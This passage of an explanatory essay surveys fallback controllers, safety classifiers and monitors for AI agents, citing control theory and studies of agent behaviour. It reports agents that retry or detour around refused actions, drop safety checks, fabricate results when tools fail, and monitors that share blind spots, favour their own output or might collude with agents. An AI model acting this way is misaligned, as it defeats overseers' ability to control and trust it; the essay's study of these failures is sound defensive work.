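The user sees a notice, and the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who build software on these models have to set up the fallback themselves.

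Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and the classifiers weren't yet precise. An August update cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. The announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks or the share of the remaining ones that are false alarms.

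After Amazon researchers found a way around Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic trained a new version that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new version also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

The only absolute figure is for a narrower restriction, on using Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. The company at first limited the model's help without telling users, but after criticism it apologised and made the restriction visible. Telling users matters because someone who doesn't know that the system has reduced the model's abilities has no reason to check its work more carefully.

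### What a weaker model makes safe

A weaker model can be a very good fallback against misuse. Suppose the system must prevent anyone from getting help with a biological weapon that they couldn't get elsewhere. If Opus 5 can't provide that help, it won't do so however cleverly the user phrases the request. The fallback then works from every state it could inherit, as long as the classifier acts before Fable 5 has written anything dangerous. This is close to what Simplex requires, although the evidence that Opus 5 can't help comes from capability tests, not a proof.

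It also explains why so many false alarms from the classifiers are acceptable. A student whose question about viruses goes to Opus 5 still gets an answer, probably a good one. The loss from using the fallback, F in the condition for switching, is therefore small, while the possible harm is enormous. F would be much larger for each false alarm if the filter simply refused to answer.

Diverting requests to a weaker model protects only against what the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's technique, it found that several older models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so the technique hadn't given anyone a new ability, even though it had got past the classifier. For the same reason, diverting such a request to an older model wouldn't have prevented much.

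A line of models can also stop being a suitable fallback as newer versions become more capable. Opus 5 is allowed to answer biology questions that Fable 5 is not, because Opus 5 is less capable of the long research tasks that worry Anthropic. Opus 5.5 is more capable at biology than Opus 5, so it needs a fallback of its own. Each new model needs to be tested to find out what it can safely take over.

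Switching also makes the whole system harder to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or an older model, Opus, answered them. Results for either model alone don't describe a system that switches between them.

### Mistakes in the middle of a task

A less capable model may well be more likely to cause accidents, such as deleting the wrong file. In the 682 coding tasks that Wu and colleagues ran, a recent agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, caused harm in 20% of runs with no approval system, while an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caused harm in 53%. This gap was larger than the effect of any approval system they tested. The comparison covers only two models, from different companies, and both did whole tasks instead of taking over halfway. Still, it is a good reason to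 doubt that an older model is a safe fallback.

Taking over a task halfway is probably harder than starting it afresh, because the weaker model inherits a plan it might not have chosen and may not fully understand. Suppose Fable 5 is halfway through the database migration described earlier and opens a security log containing code from an attempted break-in. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, so the log alone could trigger a switch to Opus 4.8, even though nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Opus 4.8 would then have to finish the migration, which would be no easier than before.

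If the switch came at step 10 of a 100-step task, the weaker model would also have to do the remaining 90 steps. Suppose the stronger model makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of steps and the weaker one in 1%, independently each time. The chance of at least one serious mistake in those 90 steps would be 36% with the stronger model and 60% with the weaker one. These rates are invented, but they show how a modest difference in ability can add up. With automatic switching turned off, the task would instead pause with the two databases out of sync.

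The fallback therefore causes very little disruption when the user asks a single question but can cause a great deal in the middle of a long task, even when the classifier makes the same decision. A designer could reduce this disruption by letting the stronger model finish the current batch of records before switching, provided that the flagged content had nothing to do with the work. That would require a second judgement about whether finishing was safe.

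An older language model is less capable than its successor but, unlike the Boeing 777's secondary controller, no easier to verify. Tests can give some evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, but showing that it could take over the migration would require testing it from many half-finished states.

It would be more promising to give a weaker model a smaller job. For the release agent, the host could limit the fallback to canceling a deployment that hasn't started or restoring the previous version of the software. The model would then only have to choose between two actions that people had already tested, and ordinary software could enforce that limit.

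## What new failures does switching cause?

Limiting a fallback to a few tested actions makes it more dependable, but the switch itself can still cause the system to fail. In control theory, alternating between two good controllers can give a bad result. Language-model agents add other failures, because when an action is refused, the agent reads the refusal and makes a new plan.

### Two stable controllers, one unstable machine

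A controller is stable if it brings the machine back to its target after a disturbance. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard example of two stable systems that become unstable when combined. The machine's state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target is for both to be zero. With a prime for the rate of change per second, the two controllers move the state like this:

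Controller 1: x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −100x₁ − x₂

Controller 2: x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂ and x₂′ = −10x₁ − x₂

Under either controller alone, the state circles the target about five times a second, gradually getting closer along a long, thin spiral. In one quarter turn its distance from the target roughly triples, and in the next it falls to slightly less than it was at the start.

The two spirals are stretched in different directions. Suppose the machine uses controller 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and controller 2 whenever they have the same sign. Each controller is then active only during the quarter turns when it drives the state outwards, so the distance from the target triples every 0.05 seconds and grows about 80-fold in one full turn. If we swap the controllers in the rule, each is active only while it drives the state inwards, and the machine reaches its target much faster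 than with either one alone.

One remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, which is how long the machine must keep one controller before switching to the other. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that switching between stable systems is harmless if it is slow enough, and the problem is to work out how slow. In the example, the stretched path can multiply the distance by at most √10, or about 3.2, while the steady decay multiplies it by e⁻ᵗ after t seconds. The decay therefore outweighs the stretching if the machine always keeps each controller for longer than about 1.15 seconds.

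A safety monitor can apply this remedy only to the switch back from the fallback. When a car is about to leave its recoverable set, the fallback has to take over at once, however recent the last switch was. In the example, the decay would then have to offset the stretching from both controllers, a factor of 10, so the fallback would have to stay in control for at least 2.3 seconds each time.

Another remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for switching and switching back. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. With a single threshold at 20, it could keep turning the heating on and off.

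Designers need neither remedy if they can find one measure of distance from the target that shrinks under both controllers, because any pattern of switching is then stable. According to the TU Delft slides, such a measure also always exists if every pattern of switching is stable.

This kind of instability doesn't invalidate the Simplex proof, because a correct monitor still keeps the machine in the recoverable set, but the machine may never finish its task. The robot groups described earlier had this problem because they kept alternating between approaching their targets and driving away from each other.

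### When to return control

In early versions of Simplex, an advanced controller that proposed an unrecoverable command was disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This prevents rapid switching but gives up the better controller for the rest of the task. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues propose two rules for returning control automatically to a neural network. The monitor can simulate the network for several steps and return control only if the simulation triggers no new alarm. More simply, it can wait until the machine is well away from the boundary where the monitor would have to switch again.

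The designers used the simpler rule for a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. At full speed the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, and the designers require another 0.21 metres of clearance. The fallback takes over if the network's next command would leave an obstacle less than 0.41 metres away. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so it is guaranteed at least 0.4 seconds of control before the next switch.

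While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands. The rover doesn't carry them out, but the system uses them to retrain the network, with a large penalty for any that would have caused an alarm. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 rounds of retraining. In tests without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. It reached the target in 865 runs before retraining and in 970 afterwards. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places in all these runs, but the network also did well, though not perfectly, on random layouts it hadn't trained on.

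The second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and no controller can remove insulin once it has been given, so the fallback can only turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately began with a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. When tested without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did.

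If a safety filter corrects the advanced controller's commands during training without penalizing the originals, the controller can remain as unsafe as before. In a separate test with an inverted pendulum, the researchers trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with a safe one and learning only from the replacement. These networks proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that received a penalty for the original command did so in none.

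Doing the same with a language-model agent would be hard, because the host would have to run the agent several steps ahead in a realistic copy of its surroundings to find out whether it was ready to resume. Hosts also don't normally retrain a model mid-task, but they can change what it reads, especially the message that explains why an action didn't go through.

### Interrupting a run that would have succeeded

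Even a message can do harm if the agent was doing well. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without an intervention, r the chance that intervening rescues such a run, and d the chance that it ruins a run that would have succeeded. Intervening helps only if pr is greater than (1 − p)d, which means that

p > d/(r + d)

Suppose interventions rescue 30% of failing runs and ruin 20% of successful ones. Intervening then raises the success rate only if more than 40% of runs would otherwise fail. If the agent fails 20% of the time, intervening in 100 runs would rescue 6 and ruin 16.

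*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* tested a language model that, given one failing run and one successful run, ranked the failing one as riskier 94% of the time. Yet the effect of acting on its warnings ranged from no change in the agent's success rate to a fall of 26 percentage points. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, however, the paper reports a gain of 2.8 points. Because a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how often its interruptions rescue failing runs (r) or derail runs that would have succeeded (d), developers need to measure both rates in a pilot before they let it interrupt an agent.

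### What the fallback inherits

A fallback that takes over partway through a task needs information about what the agent has already done. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has processed a customer's refund, but its email tool fails before it can send the confirmation. The paper's system has a map of which tools can replace which, so it can send a text message instead without calling a language model. It calls the model only when no route is left, for instance to choose a lesser goal when every payment provider is down.

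Suppose a weaker model took over at this point. If it had only the customer's original request, it might pay the refund a second time, as can happen after a restore. The host's log would prevent this because it records the payment. But the log wouldn't help if the agent had also told the customer that a voucher was on its way. That promise and anything the customer asked the agent not to do exist only in the conversation.

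The fallback can learn which actions the agent completed from the host's log, and what the agent promised from the conversation itself. This is safer than relying on a summary written by the agent, because the agent is the unverified part of the system. Using these records would not correct a mistake that the agent had already treated as fact, such as a wrong total copied into a draft report.

### How an agent responds to a refusal

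In Simplex, the advanced controller's reaction to losing control doesn't matter, because the fallback has taken over. But when a host refuses a single call, as in auto mode, the agent usually stays in control and may treat the refusal as another obstacle to its goal.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examined agents that prepared a change and then tried to make it after the underlying data had changed. For example, an agent might decide to shut down an idle server just before someone starts using it. In the cases below, the host blocked the change and no repeat of it would have been safe. The explanation made a large difference to how often the agents tried again:

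| What the host told the agent | Blocks followed by another attempt |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with data from a copy | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value observed | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the agent current data and telling it that a condition had failed. The last step added less than the five-point difference specified in the study's protocol. The host blocked unsafe attempts in every version, so the explanation changed only how persistently the agents tried. That persistence still matters when a monitor makes mistakes, and a limit on refusals, like the one in auto mode, is one way to end a loop of blocked attempts.

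An agent may also do damage by replacing a broken tool with a more powerful one. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this, *Recovery Gone Too Far* (Liwen Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents called a substitute tool after an ordinary fault, such as a service refusing requests because it had received too many. Whether the substitute was acceptable depended on the state of what it acted on. For example, a forced push, which overwrites the shared history of a software project, may be harmless on a branch that only the agent uses, but it can remove a colleague's work on a shared branch. The agents crossed the boundary of their task in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios. In those scenarios a substitute could do harm, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. The study proposes a monitor that withholds the substitute call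 once.

No one had refused anything in that study. When a host refuses an action, agents sometimes reach the same effect by another route. A refusal should therefore cover the effect as well as the call. If a host won't let an agent put a customer list where an outside company can read it, it should also refuse every later call in the session that would have the same result, whichever tool the agent uses.

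Lian and colleagues tested this with four models in 43 scenarios. The host recorded each refused effect and blocked any later call that would produce it, so, as expected, no agent then reached a refused effect. The rule barely reduced completion of ordinary tasks after genuine faults, where switching tools was the right response. Agents completed 81% of these tasks with the rule and 83% without it.

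A second language model did much worse as a guard. It let through only 7% of the high-risk effects, but completion after genuine faults fell to 9%. It blocked 90% of the calls it reviewed after a refusal and 88% of those after a fault, although its instructions allowed the agent to change tools after a fault. The host had direct information about which failures were refusals, while the guard had to infer this from the same text the agent read.

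The rule works only if the host can recognise the effect. Each test scenario came with a program that did this. A developer could write such a program fairly easily for one folder or one payment, but for a refusal like "don't tell the supplier about the delay", the host would have to judge the meaning of every outgoing message.

### Losing the safety checks

Switching plans can also drop a protection that the original plan included. Suppose an agent must scan a report for confidential information before uploading it, and the scanner stops working. The agent could find another scanner, wait or tell the user. But it could also upload the report unscanned, and the user would still see a completed task.

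*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 kinds of task. The agents had to keep a copy of a file before changing it, scan files before uploading them, or validate access before querying a database. Some of the 756 runs had no faults, some had random faults, and some had targeted faults, in which the protective step itself failed. Agents dropped a protection after the fault in 41 (16.5%) of the 249 runs with targeted faults that ended normally, and in 9 of the 247 with random faults. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that measured only completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

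Even when nothing failed, agents skipped the protections in a third of runs, compared with about half of the runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it often hadn't been using one. It worked unprotected from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. DeepSeek Flash, by contrast, kept the protections in all 36 of its runs.

A second experiment varied how the protective tool reported its failure. Agents dropped the protection in 30% to 34% of runs, whether the tool reported a definite failure, an incomplete result or an unknown one. In 68 runs, they kept planning unprotected actions even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

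This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a precise explanation nearly eliminated retries. One likely reason is that in the earlier case the host had blocked the action itself and explained why, whereas here a preliminary step had failed and nothing prevented the agent from going ahead with the main action. A good explanation helps when the host also enforces the rule, but seems to work poorly without enforcement.

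Ma and colleagues therefore tie each protection to an action's effect. Their host software, ARGUS, blocks a file upload unless it has evidence that a scan covered the file's exact contents and that someone authorised the destination. The agent can use any suitable scanner, but it has to scan the file again if the contents change afterwards. Similarly, a copy protects the original only if the agent makes it before the edit, although both orders use the same two tools.

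In a third experiment, with 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without this enforcement. A correctly built gate should achieve that, so the results are more informative about whether agents could still finish their tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the protective tool kept failing and the host only blocked unsafe actions. It completed 21 of 33 when the host also explained which protections were missing and how to obtain them. With the same change, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Two other models gained little, one because it already finished nearly every task. ARGUS can also check a whole recovery plan in advance, but the agents carried out only 21 such plans, so most of the benefit must have come from the explanations.

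### Invented answers

An agent can also finish a task by making up what a failed tool didn't provide. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer in 46% and admitted failure or gave no answer in 37%. In the other 17%, they stated something false as fact. This false-statement rate ranged from 6% to 26% across models.

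The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | False answer | Admitted failure or gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Incomplete data looks like a normal result, so the agents rarely questioned it. To check whether what the tool returned caused the false answers, the researchers made the same call fail in different ways. The agents gave false answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

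An overloaded database can fall back to returning only the rows that are ready, or an old saved copy. A person might notice that the page looks short, but an agent may treat the partial result as complete, so returning an error message is often safer.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that reviewed the agent's steps after an error and compared its final answer with the tools' output. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. When data was missing, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. There was often no error to trigger the review, and a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received, so the comparison can miss the fault. Telling the agents to report missing data honestly didn't help with this fault, because they hadn't detected that anything was missing.

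*When the Database Fails* (2026) found something similar in small models that help with bookings. A structured prompt for recovering from database failures cut invented answers by 42% to 50%, but 6% to 37% remained. The hardest case was a database that returned results from the wrong subject area.

It isn't clear that larger models solve the problem. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with faults based on problems reported for 1,774 public tool projects. The agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although more than 90% of the runs still ended normally. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion, but both came from the same family, so this is weak evidence about the best current models. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4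 gave false answers much less often than the other models, but still did so in 27% of runs with missing data.

Agents also build silent fallbacks into the software they write. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, describes asking an agent to group a wiki's pages by topic. Agents given such a job usually add a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the main one fails. The developer may then not realise that the main method has never worked.

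### Many systems falling back at once

A fallback that is safe for one system may be dangerous when many systems use it at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Other drivers can go round one car stopped at a dead traffic light, but dozens stopped in the same few streets can block one another, the emergency services and whoever comes to move them, a problem that testing a single car wouldn't reveal.

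The people who help are also a shared resource. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each of which needs two minutes of remote help every ten hours. That is 100 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy, so a staff of ten is normally enough. If the traffic lights go out and 300 cars need help within a few minutes, the ten people have 600 minutes of work, and the last car waits about an hour. The fallback would have looked fast and reliable in the company's records until that day, because earlier requests had been independent of each other.

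Software agents could fail in the same way. If an update made a monitor flag a common harmless command, thousands of agents might hand control to their users in the same minute, or switch to the same weaker model and overload its servers. *Your Fallback Path Is the Only Untested Code in Production* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that a fallback's delays and costs can cause a second failure, and recommends testing the fallback before an incident. The test would need to include many agents switching at once.

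Switching back can also cause a failure. If every agent returns to the main model as soon as it recovers, the sudden load may bring it down again, and the whole fleet will alternate between the main model and the fallback. A minimum stay in the fallback doesn't prevent this if it is the same length for every agent. The operator has to let agents return a few at a time or give each one a random delay.

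## Can the monitor and the agent fail together, or collude?

A monitor is useful only if it detects the mistakes that the agent makes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* gives an example of a mistake that a monitor could easily make too. An agent that has to free disk space finds a folder called "active" on a backup volume. It takes the name to mean backups that are still being written, and proposes deleting the contents. But the folder holds the database's only active restore points, so if a disk failed after the deletion, the data would be permanently lost.

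If the monitor is also a language model, it might approve the command because it misreads the folder's name in the same way as the agent. It might be lenient because the command resembles one it would have written. Or it might recognise the danger and stay silent to help the agent. Only the last case involves intent, and there is much more evidence about the first two.

### Shared blind spots

A common-cause failure is one in which two supposedly separate components fail for the same reason. Suppose two monitors check every action, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is

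p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each monitor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors always miss the same actions.

| Correlation | Dangerous actions that both miss | Share of one monitor's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

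If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor misses more than half of the actions that the first one misses, although it misses only 10% overall. A single monitor can fail in the same way if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it watches.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for the probability that two monitors with different miss rates both miss: p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. This probability can't exceed the smaller miss rate.

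Making monitors more accurate can help more than making their misses less correlated. Suppose two monitors each miss 10%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Halving the correlation lowers the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 3.25%, while halving both miss rates and keeping the correlation at 0.5 lowers it to 2.6%. In an extreme case from Anthropic's study of professional testers, the correlation between the testers' misses and the monitor's was only about 0.09, but the testers missed so much that their approval added almost no protection.

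### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. N-version programming runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases.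 On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two ways this can happen. Programs from both universities had faults in common, so having different teachers and classmates was not enough to prevent them.

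Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed what they did. They thought the method might still be useful, but that anyone who assumed the versions failed independently would overestimate its reliability.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the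 circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that took the majority's answer. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting could not remove mistakes that most of a group shared, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

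### Correlated errors between language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have given 33%. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but a monitor may share a larger proportion of the mistakes its agent still makes.

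In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Because of these shared errors, a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

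Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven companies had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

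Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. Many of these questions were ambiguous, and some of the errors were interpretations that a minority of people shared. But on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

### Leniency towards familiar output

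A monitor may also be lenient about a mistake by a model from its own family that it would have reported in another family's work. This is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore had four families of models judge the same pairs of answers. Answers by Qwen models won 62% of the time with a Qwen judge and 54% with the other judges. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although no judge rated its own answers.

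Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. To the judges, each token in their own family's answers was about twice as predictable as in other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the measured favouritism by 61%. Familiarity would also explain why hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doing so removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own answers.

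*CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, however, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own families. Clear rules about what counts as dangerous may leave a judge less room for favouritism than choosing the better of two essays would, though the study didn't test this explanation.

Favouring one essay over another is also quite different from approving a dangerous command. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a monitor's work by asking ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated the same actions both in the conversation where they had just taken them and in a new conversation that presented them as material from the user.

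The models were often much more lenient in the original conversation. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. Some ratings became stricter instead, but such large shifts in that direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the models more time to reason didn't consistently help. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the leniency depended more on how the conversation was laid out.

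Developers can easily overlook this problem because they often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources, where the effect is weak or absent. The monitor then does worse than it did in testing when it reviews its own model's work. To fix this, the host only has to start a new conversation for each review. A new conversation doesn't help with shared blind spots, because the same model may misread the backup folder in any conversation.

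### Tirole's model of collusion

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) set out a standard economic model of collusion in human organisations. In this model, an owner can't tell how hard a worker is trying, so they employ a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about how easy the job is, and can hide it but can't forge it.

For example, a job might take ten hours in bad conditions and six in good ones, at $50 an hour. The owner pays for ten hours unless the supervisor shows that conditions were good. When they are good, hiding the evidence is worth four hours' pay, or $200, to the worker. If the supervisor gets a $150 bonus for reporting the evidence, the worker can offer $175 for silence, and both gain. If the bonus is more than $200, the worker would lose money by matching it. So honest reporting must be worth more to the supervisor than the largest side payment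 the worker could make.

The owner can recover the average cost of the bonuses by lowering the supervisor's basic wage, but a supervisor who dislikes an uncertain income will want compensation for the risk. The owner can also change the job so that the worker gains less from hidden evidence. In later versions of the model, a side payment is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. If the worker can pay only in favours, and the supervisor values $200 of favours at $100, a bonus just over $100 is enough to prevent collusion.

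The model also predicts which evidence the supervisor will hide. When conditions are bad, the worker wants the owner to know, so the supervisor has no reason to hide it. The owner therefore learns about the worker's difficulties more reliably than about the worker's advantages. A monitor that colluded with an agent would similarly report evidence in the agent's favour and leave out evidence against it.

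The central condition also applies to language models. A monitor will report danger reliably only if reporting serves whatever goals it learned in training better than silence does. The advice to lower the stakes applies too, because an agent with a $50 spending limit gains little from a silent monitor. The distinction between hiding and forging also applies. If a monitor reports that a folder contains the only restore points, the host can check, but an approval gives the host no such evidence, so silence is the harder problem.

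The figures are much less useful because, although the owner can work out the $200, nobody can reliably measure how much a model values an outcome, or be sure that rewarding honest reports in training has produced a lasting preference for them. A side payment may also be unnecessary. If the monitor and the agent are copies of one model with the same hidden goal, the monitor benefits from staying silent.

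In another respect, Tirole's model may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the worker and supervisor can trust each other to keep a secret bargain, but two AI models that keep no memory of each other and exchange only a tool call and a verdict have no obvious way to reward silence or enforce a promise.

### Would many different systems collude?

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), that very capable AI systems can be used to check one another even if people trust none of them. Collusion works only if none of the systems that could expose it do so. Operators can make this unlikely by using systems with different training, goals and information, limiting what the systems can communicate or remember, and rewarding each for finding faults in the others' work. Each system then has an incentive to expose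 collusion, and adding systems makes collusion harder because more of them have to cooperate.

Suppose each of five monitors has a 50% chance of reporting a dangerous plan. The chance that none reports it is about 3% if they decide independently, but 50% if they are copies that always make the same decision. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the systems differing in ways that make their decisions less correlated, and the research on correlated errors suggests that models from different companies may not differ in those ways. However, that research measured mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals.

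Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), that sufficiently advanced systems might cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, without exchanging any messages. Playing them off against each other would then stop working, and adding more systems wouldn't help, because the whole group could behave like a single agent. But this kind of cooperation requires each system to predict the others very accurately, and the people in charge can make that harder by withholding information about the others.

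A monitor rewarded for finding faults could also earn the reward by inventing them. Drexler's proposal is therefore most convincing where someone can verify an accusation. One honest monitor is enough to save the restore points, because the host can check its report by looking in the folder. But if a monitor reports that a long business plan is subtly harmful, people may be unable to tell which system is right.

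### Choosing a different monitor

Using a monitor from a different model family did little to prevent shared mistakes in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 models from five families judge whether statements were true. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity, using two kinds of simple classifier. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing the actual pair is much more informative than checking that the models come from different companies. A monitor from a different family may still help protect against collusion between copies of a model that share a goal, which these tests didn't cover.

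Giving the monitor different information may help more. *Synergistic Simplex* works out when a car's safety monitor can use output from the unverified system it checks. A monitor that looks for missed obstacles can use the main system's lane detector, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. It must not use any processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault there could cause errors in both the detector and its monitor.

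By the same reasoning, a monitor that reviews a backup deletion should get the list of restore points from the host, not from the agent's summary. Claude Code's auto mode partly follows this principle, since its monitor doesn't see the agent's reasoning. The monitor can't be completely separated from the agent, because it has to read the proposed action. If that action contains text written by a stranger, an instruction hidden in the text could manipulate both models.

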